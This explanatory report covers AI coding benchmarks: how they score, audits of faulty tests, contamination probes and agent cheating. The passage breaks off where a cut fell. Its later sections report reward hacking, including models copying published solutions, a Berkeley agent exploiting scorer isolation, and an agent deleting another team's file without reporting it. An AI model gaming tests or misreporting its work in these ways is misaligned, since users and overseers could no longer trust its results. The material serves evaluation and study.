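Terminal-Bench gives an agent a job to finish using a *terminal*, a window for typing commands to a computer. More than 100 contributors and reviewers helped build the current series of tasks. The 66 tasks in version 4.0 include a faulty payments pipeline and a slow website, but many go beyond ordinary programming into areas such as medical claims, freight schedules and musical harmony.

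One programming task quoted in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) requires the agent to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Hidden tests first check that the replacement's answers match the original's on many kinds of network, including empty ones. They then check that it is at least 5,000 times as fast on average. The instructions state both requirements, so the agent doesn't have to guess what the user wants. This makes the scoring fair and the task a good test of problem-solving, though few requests at work are so precise.

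A task counts as solved only if the agent's output passes the tests. The tests run in a separate container (a sealed-off software environment), so they are harder to tamper with, and evaluators can regrade old work after fixing a faulty test. Each Terminal-Bench task has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach.

The version number matters a great deal on this benchmark. On version 2.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.64 percent and GPT-6 Astra 87.27, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, so the test barely separated them. Version 3.0 introduced harder tasks, and the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 to 12.7 points, Terminal-Bench reports. Version 4.0 dropped eight tasks, two because all the latest models solved them every time and two because solutions had become public. Evaluators must rerun the models when the first digit changes, but only need to regrade when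 the second does. Version 4.1 therefore keeps the 66 tasks and changes the tests that grade them.

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reproduces a leaderboard from before the November launches. Opus 5.5 leads it with 64.8 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8 and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol with 58.2 each. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has run newer models itself. Its *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2 percent, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1. Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5.2 is 67.6, according to thezvi. One task is worth about 1.5 points, so these last four models are within about two or three tasks of each other.

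### Long projects: FrontierSWE and MirrorCode

FrontierSWE's tasks are closer to whole projects. One is to rebuild git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in the language Zig. Others, according to Epoch AI, are to decode speech from recordings of brain activity and to train a weather forecasting model. With 34 tasks, five runs per task and up to 20 hours per run, testing one model can take 3,400 hours of agent time.

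Each run gets a score from 0 to 100 percent, and the headline score is the average. Partial credit makes sense for such large jobs, because an agent that rebuilds most of git has done something useful. But the average doesn't show how many projects the agent finished, which matters a lot to a customer. Fable 5.2's 69.9 percent could mean that it finished 24 of the 34 projects and got nowhere on the rest, or that it did about 70 percent of the work on every one. The leaderboard also gives the best and worst of the five runs, and the worst is a useful guide for anyone who plans to run a job only once.

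Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra, which scored 65.5 percent, is fairly small compared with its gain over Anthropic's previous version, Fable 5.1. That version scored 56.3 percent, according to Hindustan Times.

MirrorCode, from Epoch AI and the nonprofit evaluator METR, has a stricter scoring rule. The agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of them hidden. The 25 programs range from small utilities to compression tools and interpreters (programs that run other programs). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The benchmark also allows unusually long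 runs, one of which lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

In those results, Opus 4.7 solved 56 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32 percent. No model solved any of the largest tasks. All three models have since had successors, so these scores are of little use for judging the autumn's flagships. Failed attempts typically passed 90 percent or more of the tests, so the same work might have scored far higher under FrontierSWE's kind of scoring.

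MirrorCode suits claims about porting a program to another language, as in Bun's move to Rust, because the old program defines exactly what the new one must do. It is weaker evidence about projects where someone first has to decide what the software should do. The target programs are open source, so their code may have been in the models' training data. Early checks suggested that memorization didn't account for most of the results, but Epoch AI and METR couldn't rule out some effect.

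### SWE Atlas: questions about a codebase

A developer who misunderstands a program can easily break it, but tests of finished code measure an agent's understanding only indirectly. SWE Atlas includes 124 tasks that ask for an explanation instead of a fix. In one, a user of k6, a tool that sends heavy traffic to websites, suspects a bug because every request after the first shows a connection time of exactly zero. The correct explanation is that the later requests reuse an open connection, so no time goes into connecting.

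The agent can run the software and investigate before it answers. Experts have listed the facts that a correct answer must contain, 12.3 per task on average, and another language model checks the answer against each one. An answer that omits any listed fact fails. For example, a correct answer for k6 must also explain why one Windows machine sometimes shows zeros everywhere. Scale raised the limit on the agent's steps from 250 to 500 for newer models.

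The top models scored about 30 percent on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* when it came out. If a model gets each of 12 facts right 90 percent of the time, and the facts are independent, it gets all 12 right only 28 percent of the time ($0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$), so a low score can come from answers that are mostly right. Such answers may be good enough for a developer who only wants to find their way around a new project, but not for one who needs the missing fact. Scale also has tasks on writing tests and on *refactoring*, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

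### FrontierCode

FrontierCode also grades how the agent wrote the code, while the other tests mostly grade what a program does or what an agent says about it. Its tasks come from *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for projects they run and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's. They contain a short request and the project's general rules, and the agent has to work out the rest from the code.

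The maintainer divides the grading criteria into *blockers*, which would stop them accepting the change, and non-blockers, such as readable style. Ordinary hidden tests check whether the code works. An automatic scope check can limit which files the agent changes and how many lines it adds. Another check runs the tests the agent wrote on the old, broken code, where they must fail to show that they detect the bug. For style, a language model reviews the change against the maintainer's written criterion. A language model can also adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so that a good solution doesn't fail because it gave a function a different name.

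Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tests the grading criteria on a deliberately bad solution and on a good one quite unlike the original. If the bad solution passes or the good one fails, the criteria need more work.

### Scoring an invented submission

A submission that misses any blocker scores zero. One that meets them all scores between 70 and 100 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, depending on which non-blockers it meets. The blockers are thus worth 70 points together, and the non-blockers share the other 30 by weight:

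$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any blocker fails} \\ 70 + \text{points for non-blockers met} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the maintainer of the web shop turned the login bug into such a task, with these criteria:

| Criterion | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can log in however they type the capitals | Blocker | |
| All existing tests still pass | Blocker | |
| Customers whose addresses differ only in capitals keep separate accounts | Blocker | |
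| The fix reuses the shop's own function for cleaning up addresses | Non-blocker | 15 |
| The agent's new test covers both Ann and Bob | Non-blocker | 10 |
| Names in the code are clear | Non-blocker | 5 |

One agent meets all three blocking criteria but writes its own clean-up code instead of reusing the shop's, so it loses 15 points and scores 85. Another agent submits the earlier lower-case fix. Its tidy code earns all 30 points for non-blockers but fails the third criterion, so it scores zero. It would have passed under SWE-bench's rule, which depends only on the tests.

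If five attempts by one model earn 85, 0, 100, 0 and 85, the model's score on the task is the average, 54, but a user who ran the model once would have got either a good fix or one the maintainer would reject. A score also gives a range for how often the model passed. Fable 5.2 scores 49.1 percent on version 2.0. Since every passing attempt earns between 70 and 100 and every failing attempt earns 0, it met all the blockers in 49 to 70 percent of its attempts.

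A model's score depends a good deal on what the maintainer chooses as a blocker. In one task, the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of long warnings but printed the remaining lines the old way. The user sees the same text, but the change fails a blocker. Lu and colleagues defend this because, if someone later redirected warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each long warning would move. This is a real defect of a kind that experienced reviewers look for. Still, another maintainer might have accepted the change with a comment, and the model would then have scored at least 70 instead of zero.

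### Why scores fell from version 1.1 to 2.0

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026 with scores for eight models on both versions, each at its best effort level.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0 | 23.9 | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | −19.0 |
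| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | −24.6 |

Cognition compared the same models on both versions, so the lower scores don't mean the models got worse. The new tasks are bigger, with reference solutions that change 67 percent more files and 89 percent more lines than in version 1.1, and they now include security patches and work on speed.

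There are also 43 percent more blockers, and missing any one of them results in a zero. If a model meets each blocker independently and as often as before, its pass rate falls from $P$ to about $P^{1.43}$. If we treat the scores as rough pass rates, this formula gives about 42 percent for Opus 5.5 and 41 percent for GPT-6 Astra, slightly below their actual scores. But it gives 37 percent for SWE-2 and 31 percent for Kimi K3, far above their actual scores. The extra blockers could therefore explain the two leaders' whole drop, but only about half of the drop for SWE-2 and Kimi K3.

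The rest may come from the kind of blocker Cognition added. Version 2.0 puts more weight on *thoroughness*, meaning requirements that nobody states but that a careful developer would work out from the code. If the issue describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both. A model could be very good at following detailed instructions and still miss such requirements. That would explain why the gap between the first and last models in the table was under 11 points on version 1.1 and is almost 28 points on version 2.0.

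Developers may also have fitted their models to the older test, even without training on its tasks. A team that keeps whichever trial version of its model scores best will gradually end up with one that suits the test. SWE-2 is the model most open to this suspicion, because Cognition built both it and the benchmark, and it fell from third place to sixth among these eight. But Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost about as many points, and their makers didn't build the benchmark. The simpler explanation is that all three are weaker at the new kind of task, though the table can't rule out either explanation.

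Cognition sells coding agents, so with FrontierCode it is grading its own products and its competitors'. It deserves some credit for publishing a table in which its own model does badly. Artificial Analysis also runs the same 132 tasks, with a judge model it chose itself, so outsiders have a check on the scores, but they can't check whether the criteria are reasonable because Cognition doesn't publish the tasks.

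Readers should also check which part of FrontierCode a launch table covers. The first version had three nested sets, and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent on the hardest 50 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 51.8 percent on all 150.

### Which test fits which claim

A claim about coding is usually narrower than it sounds and may not cover the work the buyer needs done. For each kind of work, the table gives the test to look for first and the main reason for caution.

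| Claim | Test | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| It fixes reported bugs | SWE-bench Pro | The answers to the public tasks are online |
| It works well at the command line | Terminal-Bench 4.x | Many tasks have little to do with programming |
| It can carry out a long project | FrontierSWE v2 | The score includes half-finished work |
| It can port an existing program | MirrorCode | Few scores for recent models |
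| Its code is good enough to merge | FrontierCode 2.0 | The tasks are private, and a seller of coding agents wrote the rules |
| It understands unfamiliar code | SWE Atlas | One missing fact fails the whole answer |

DeepSWE is a useful second check on bug-fixing ability. SWE-bench Verified is now useful mainly for comparing models over time, since its scores go back to 2024. FrontierCode and SWE Atlas are the most relevant benchmarks for a company that wants an agent to look after an old payroll system, because the agent will mostly make modest changes to code that other people wrote and will have to maintain. A startup building software from scratch on a deadline would learn more from FrontierSWE.

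The choice of benchmark can change how models rank. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Artificial Analysis' results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while its older relative Kimi K3 came last of the eight models on FrontierCode 2.0. This isn't a direct comparison, because they are different models. Still, the first result doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro writes code that maintainers would accept. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* warns that two agents with similar combined scores can have quite different strengths, so it publishes the separate results.

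### Public, fresh or private tasks

When a benchmark's tasks are public, anyone can read them, rerun the model and report unfair tests. Terminal-Bench's team repaired 19 tasks for version 4.0, partly because users had reported problems. But public tasks can also end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. To help prevent this, the team marks its files with a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that AI companies can search for to exclude the files from training. This works only if companies exclude the marked files, and it doesn't help when someone posts a solution elsewhere without the string.

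Fresh tasks such as DeepSWE's avoid much of this at first, because models had no earlier human solution to memorise. That advantage fades once the tasks are public. A task published in August is a good test for a model that finished training in July but a weaker one for a model trained in November, so readers have to check both when the task was published and when the model was trained.

Private tasks stay useful for longer, which is a strong argument for FrontierCode and for the parts of SWE-bench Pro that Scale keeps private. But they aren't perfectly secret, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the tasks to its maker's servers. FrontierCode's tasks also come from public projects, so an agent with internet access might find the original fix. Cognition has made that fix less useful, since its reference solution differs from the one the project adopted in 80 percent of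 the tasks. Artificial Analysis gives zero to any attempt in which the agent looked up the fix.

Fresh or private tasks are better for ranking the newest models, but outsiders need tasks they can read to find out why a model failed and whether the task was fair. When a benchmark has both public and private tasks, as SWE-bench Pro does, it helps to compare a model's lead over its rivals on each set, because a lead that appears only on the public tasks may well come from memorization.

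## Faulty tests, leaked answers and cheating

Some of the passes and failures counted in a benchmark score are mistakes. A test may reject correct code or accept code that doesn't do what the task asked. The model may remember the answer from training, or the agent may find a way to pass without doing the work. A tester can't detect these problems from the published score alone, and has to examine the tests, the model's code and the log of what the agent did.

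### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent).

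About 49 of these had tests that were too strict. One task concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user wants the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developer wrote a new function for this called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load it by name, but the issue never mentions that name. An agent could get every diagram right and still fail, because the test file crashes before it checks anything.

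Another 26 or so had tests for behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function looks for whole numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder. A user reported that it misses the answer 0 in some cases. The developer who fixed this bug also fixed two others in the same change. The tests cover all three bugs, but the agent gets only this report. OpenAI often saw models make the requested fix correctly and then fail because of the other two bugs.

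Three developers had approved each of these tasks during the 2024 screening. An unfair test is probably easier to spot after a strong model has failed it dozens of times than on a first reading.

The 59.4 percent figure is the share of bad tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not across the whole benchmark. OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a good model kept failing, and these are more likely to have unfair tests. The 82 bad tasks are 16.4 percent of all 500, though the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362. The selection also made lenient tests hard to find, because models tend to pass tasks with lenient tests, so those tasks would seldom have been among the 138.

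### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In the same article, OpenAI advised other companies to switch to SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice on 8 July, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company checked the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews then covered those 286. In the first, agents built on Codex inspected each project and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The result was 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own view before looking at the software's analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent.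 OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent.

Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test expected two. An agent that followed the instructions would fail.

This audit also looked for tests that check too little and so let unfinished work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review in only 4.1 percent, the largest difference between the two reviews. Perhaps the agents were better at noticing when a test rejects good code, because that produces a failed run, than at imagining the bad code a test would accept.

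OpenAI had a motive to find fault with this benchmark. Its GPT-5.5 had trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by more than 20 points on it in June, and the audit appeared in the same week as OpenAI's next model. But the outside engineers were harsher than OpenAI's own agent-assisted review, and OpenAI had criticized SWE-bench Verified just as strongly, even though it helped create that benchmark. A better objection is that both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, so neither could catch faulty tasks that the filter had missed. Scale AI doesn't seem to have published a reply.

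### Scores above the ceiling

If nobody could honestly pass the 82 flawed tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a perfect programmer would solve the other 418 and score 83.6 percent. The record at the time of the audit was just below that, at 80.9 percent. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97.00 percent, or 485 tasks, by 1 September 2026. Even if that system solved all of the other 418 tasks, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones.

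The same calculation works for SWE-bench Pro, where Fable 5's score of 80.3 percent means it passed about 587 tasks. The result depends on whose count of broken tasks one uses.

| | Agent-assisted review | OpenAI's 30% estimate | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 219 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 512 | 482 |
| Passes at 80.3% | 587 | 587 | 587 |
| Fewest passes on broken tasks | 56 | 75 | 105 |

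There are several possible reasons for these passes, and they reflect very differently on the models.

Some of the flaws may have made a task harder but not impossible. OpenAI described the flawed Verified tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, but it chose them because o3 did not solve them consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally. A more careful model might fix the reported bug in `nthroot_mod`, try some neighbouring cases and find the other two bugs by itself, in which case its higher score would show real skill.

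A model can also guess what the tests require, but guessing can hardly explain most of the passes. OpenAI concedes that some models might guess the name `get_annotation`, which is natural for a function that gets annotations. But to pass 67 of 82 tasks by guessing, a model would have to guess right 82 percent of the time, including on tasks with far less obvious requirements.

Lenient tests can explain some of the model's passes on broken Pro tasks, because OpenAI counted tasks with such tests as broken. But even if the model passed all of the roughly 69 tasks whose main fault, according to the human reviewers, was a lenient test, it also passed at least 36 tasks with some other main fault. The same calculation with the agent-assisted figures gives at least 26. Lenient tests explain much less on Verified, because nearly all the flaws there were tests that demanded too much.

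The last possibility is that the model has memorized the answer. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Knowing this is partly ordinary expertise, since a programmer who uses Django every day would know it too, but it gives away the answer here because the task starts from code written before the parameter existed.

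On Verified, memorization and real improvement in the models seem the most likely main causes. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, which is another reason not to rank the best models by their Verified scores.

### Tests that accept too much

Both audits began with signs of trouble such as failed runs. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, started from successes and looked for passes that a benchmark should not have given. Their method works on one passing attempt at a time:

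1. An AI agent splits the task's instructions into separate requirements and looks for any that the submitted code may not meet.
2. For each suspicion it writes a new test. It keeps the test only if the gold patch passes and the submitted code fails.
3. A second agent, which judges only by the instructions, decides whether they really require the behaviour. If they do, the attempt no longer counts as a success.

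The comparison with the gold patch guards against tests that are wrong, and the second agent guards against tests that fail a correct solution because it differs from the original developer's.

In one DeepSWE task, an agent added a way to overwrite the items of a list in a chosen order, such as backwards. Its code worked when the new values came from a separate list, but could fail when they came from the list being overwritten. For example, reversing the list 1, 2, 3 should give 3, 2, 1. The code instead copies the first item into the last place, which gives 1, 2, 1 and loses the 3 that should go first. The benchmark's tests used only separate lists, so the attempt passed.

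Of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues rejected 34.4 percent. Three of the five are benchmarks that appear in launch tables:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts checked | Rejected | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

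DeepSWE does worst here, although its designers wrote its tests by hand to accept any working solution. Tests that accept more unusual solutions may also accept more bad ones. DeepSWE's tasks are also longer, so a model has more requirements to miss. A small Verified task may have only one requirement, and a model that passes the test has usually met it.

These figures need care because one confirmed fault is enough to reject an attempt, even if it involves something many programmers would never do, such as reversing a list into itself. The method also never restores an attempt that a strict test wrongly rejected, so the audit can only lower the score, and we know that strict tests are common on Verified. To save work, Yao and colleagues also tried reusing each new test on every attempt at the same task. This rejected far more attempts, but the full method agreed with only about half of those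 rejections. Most of the disagreements came from vague task instructions, so it is evidently hard to tell whether the model or the task is at fault.

Readers can't simply take 43.5 percent off Fable 5.2's DeepSWE score of 74.3, because the audited attempts came from older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the newer model may be more thorough. The study is still a reason to read some passing attempts before trusting any score, even on a benchmark with a good reputation.

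### Probing a model's memory

Companies rarely publish their models' training data, so outsiders test for contamination by questioning the models. For each task on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details of the task from the other model. A judging model rated how much new detail about the task each reply contained. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed the answer.

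All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given a task number and part of one sentence, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote out the exact condition that the fix had added. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact new pattern that Django uses to check usernames. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word.

The Opus example is weaker evidence of a memorized solution than it looks. The comment and the code below it were in Astropy until the fix deleted them, so an agent working on that task can read them. Opus clearly knew Astropy's source code well and knew which lines were at issue, but it could have quoted them without remembering the solution.

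OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks showed strong recall, so we can't use the probe to work out how many points memory adds to a score. In the same probe on SWE-bench Pro, strong recall was much rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch from memory.

Another way to check for memorised answers is to give a model the same problem several times in separate sessions. Its solutions should vary a little if it is working the problem out, but be identical if it is reciting. Song (2026) tried this in *Cross-Context Verification* with Claude Opus 4.6 on nine Verified tasks, with five sessions each. On two Django tasks, the model gave exactly the same patch every time, in under six seconds and without any analysis. The patches fitted the project's code and passed all the tests even though the model had not been shown that code, which is hard to explain without memory.

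The nine tasks included the Astropy task from OpenAI's example, on which Opus 4.6 analysed the problem and wrote different code in each session. This supports the more modest reading of that example, although Opus 4.6 is a later model. Song reports that the method separates remembered from reasoned answers perfectly, but he sorted the answers by the same behaviour that the method scores, so the perfect result isn't surprising. Nine tasks is also a very small sample. Still, the method takes few enough resources that any tester could use it as a first check.

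### Exposure, access and recall

People often call a benchmark contaminated without saying what happened. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that "contaminated" covers several claims, each needing its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model could have learned the answer in training | The solution was public before the model's training ended, and someone could connect it to the task |
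| The agent could look the answer up during the test | The test setup allowed searches or downloads that lead to it |
| The harness gave the answer away | The answer is in the prompt, the files or the examples of that exact version |
| The model remembers the answer | It does better on benchmark tasks than on similar tasks from elsewhere |
| Memory raised the score | A comparison that also rules out clearer wording and easier tasks |

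They checked the first three claims for nine setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a site that compares agents on several benchmarks. They couldn't rule out any of the three for any of the nine, but they confirmed that an answer had leaked in only four. The first result partly reflects their strict rule of treating missing evidence as "unknown", never as reassurance. In another check, they ran 40 web searches about 20 Verified tasks. Seven led straight to the solution and 23 to part of it. An agent with a search tool could therefore find many answers, but this doesn't show that any agent did.

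To test recall, Yang and colleagues paired each Verified task with a bug fix from the same project, of similar date and size, that was not in SWE-bench. They then gave two models only the issue text and asked which files the fix had changed. A model that had memorised the benchmark should do better on the Verified tasks than on the fixes paired with them. Liang and colleagues had earlier found a large difference between SWE-bench tasks, where up to 76 percent of answers were correct, and tasks from other projects, where up to 53 percent were.

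In the new comparison, almost a third of the issues contained the name of the right file, so a model could copy it from the text. Removing every pair in which either issue did this, along with one duplicate, left 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 got 71 percent of the benchmark tasks right and 61 percent of the others. The 95 percent interval for this ten-point gap runs from −3 to +23 points, so the true difference could be large or zero. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a similar result, with 64 percent on the benchmark tasks and 57 percent on the others.

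The test used 100 pairs, which was too few to be conclusive. The margin of error was about 13 points. Because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a ten-point gap would have needed roughly 170 pairs to exceed it ($100 \times (13/10)^2 \approx 169$). The comparison tasks were also public, so the models may have memorised them too, which would hide some of the effect.

A second test, in which the models tried to reproduce the fix itself, failed because the scoring program was unreliable. It flagged three of 168 answers as copies of the original. When two people checked a sample, they found five real copies. The program had caught only one of them, and its other two flags were wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about how often models reproduce solutions. Their caution is right for these results, which come from two models well behind the current flagships,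 but it isn't a reason to dismiss other evidence of memorization. A model that writes a correct patch without being shown the code, as in Song's two Django tasks, remembers something, even if nobody can say how much that adds to its score.

### Agents that cheat

A model that remembers an answer may be doing nothing wrong, since it can't easily tell memory from skill. In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent takes steps during the test to get a pass it hasn't earned. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models from several developers reached impossibly high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring or the task setup. The models hadn't misunderstood the task, since they could explain, when METR asked, that users wouldn't want this.

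A team at Berkeley built an agent solely to exploit the scoring of eight well-known agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored about 100 percent on six of them without solving a single task. The team blames poor isolation, meaning that the agent could reach things that decide its own score. This is a worst case, because the agent was built to cheat. It shows that such cheating can't be detected from a score alone, not that any company's published score came from it.

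According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis found that in ordinary runs of SWE-bench Pro, some models had copied the published solution from a project's history instead of solving the task. In mid-June 2026, it replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index. Such copying may also explain some of the 75 or more passes on broken tasks, since a copied solution passes even an unfair test.

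The replacement also changed the ranking. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Artificial Analysis' selection of Pro tasks, far below its results elsewhere. These scores don't prove that its rivals had copied answers and GPT-5.5 had not, because the two benchmarks also contain different work and a model may be better at one of them.

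Artificial Analysis now gives cheating attempts a zero on Terminal-Bench as well as on FrontierCode. On Terminal-Bench, cheating includes tampering with the tests or the scoring, taking the reference solution, fetching the answer from elsewhere, and submitting a result the agent didn't compute. Installing software and reading documentation don't count as cheating. Searching for the solution doesn't either, if the search finds nothing and the agent then works out the answer. An AI judge reads the complete record of every passing attempt, along with the task and its solution.

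Suppose a model makes three attempts at each of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks, or 198 in all. It passes 120, and the judge finds that six of those were cheating. Counting those six as failures lowers the score from 60.6 to 57.6 percent, and Artificial Analysis reports a reward hacking rate of 3 percent. The rate on this benchmark therefore equals the number of percentage points that cheating would have added to the score. Three points would have been enough to reorder the top four models on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

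The published rate leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed, so it understates how often agents try to cheat. The judge can also make mistakes, and it is a Claude model grading both Anthropic's models and its competitors'. Publishing the flagged attempts would let others check its decisions, though for FrontierCode this would reveal private tasks.

### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Each model's rate in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table adds several rates from TechRadar's *A model that cheats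 on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom scores is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships is harder to interpret. With 25 scenarios, a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 percent. Fable 5.2's rate could therefore come almost entirely from cheating in one scenario, or from occasional cheating across many kinds of work. The difference would matter to a user, but it can't be determined from the average.

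Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than Artificial Analysis does. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. No benchmark score was at stake. Gray Swan's rates therefore describe how an agent behaves when a shortcut is available, and readers cannot subtract them from a coding score.

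They can still help a tester decide where to look. In OpenAI's September table, Gemini 3.8 Flash almost matched GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE. There is no evidence that Gemini cheated there, and DeepSWE's tests may have given it no chance to. But because its rate was 62.8 percent, someone should read its logs before treating the two scores as equal.

Even a low rate of cheating adds up. Suppose an agent meets 20 tempting shortcuts in a working day and cheats on each with the same probability. At 4.1 percent, it would cheat at least once on 57 percent of days ($1 - 0.959^{20}$), and at 0.8 percent, on 15 percent of days. Gray Swan designed its scenarios to contain a temptation, so real work may offer fewer. TechRadar links the current interest in this behavior to the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

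Gray Swan (2026) funds its own public tests and controls the findings, but AI companies also hire it for private evaluations. It has published a conflict-of-interest policy. It keeps the test scenarios private, so outsiders can't judge whether each one is fair.

Other tests give quite different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero among 13 older models. The rates varied sharply with how developers had trained the models after the first stage, which fits the earlier point that training can reward a trick as readily as a solution. The rate on one test is a poor guide to the rate on another, because each test offers different opportunities to cheat.

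Telling agents not to cheat does not always stop them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, notes that agents sometimes break a rule against cheating even while mentioning the rule in their reasoning. Testers should therefore remove opportunities to cheat where possible, rather than rely on an instruction in the prompt.

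### Passing honestly without delivering the work

An agent can also pass sound tests without cheating and still not deliver what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table as a *library*, a set of parts that other programmers can reuse. Checking a library requires a program that uses it, so the 222 hidden tests ran on a small demonstration program.

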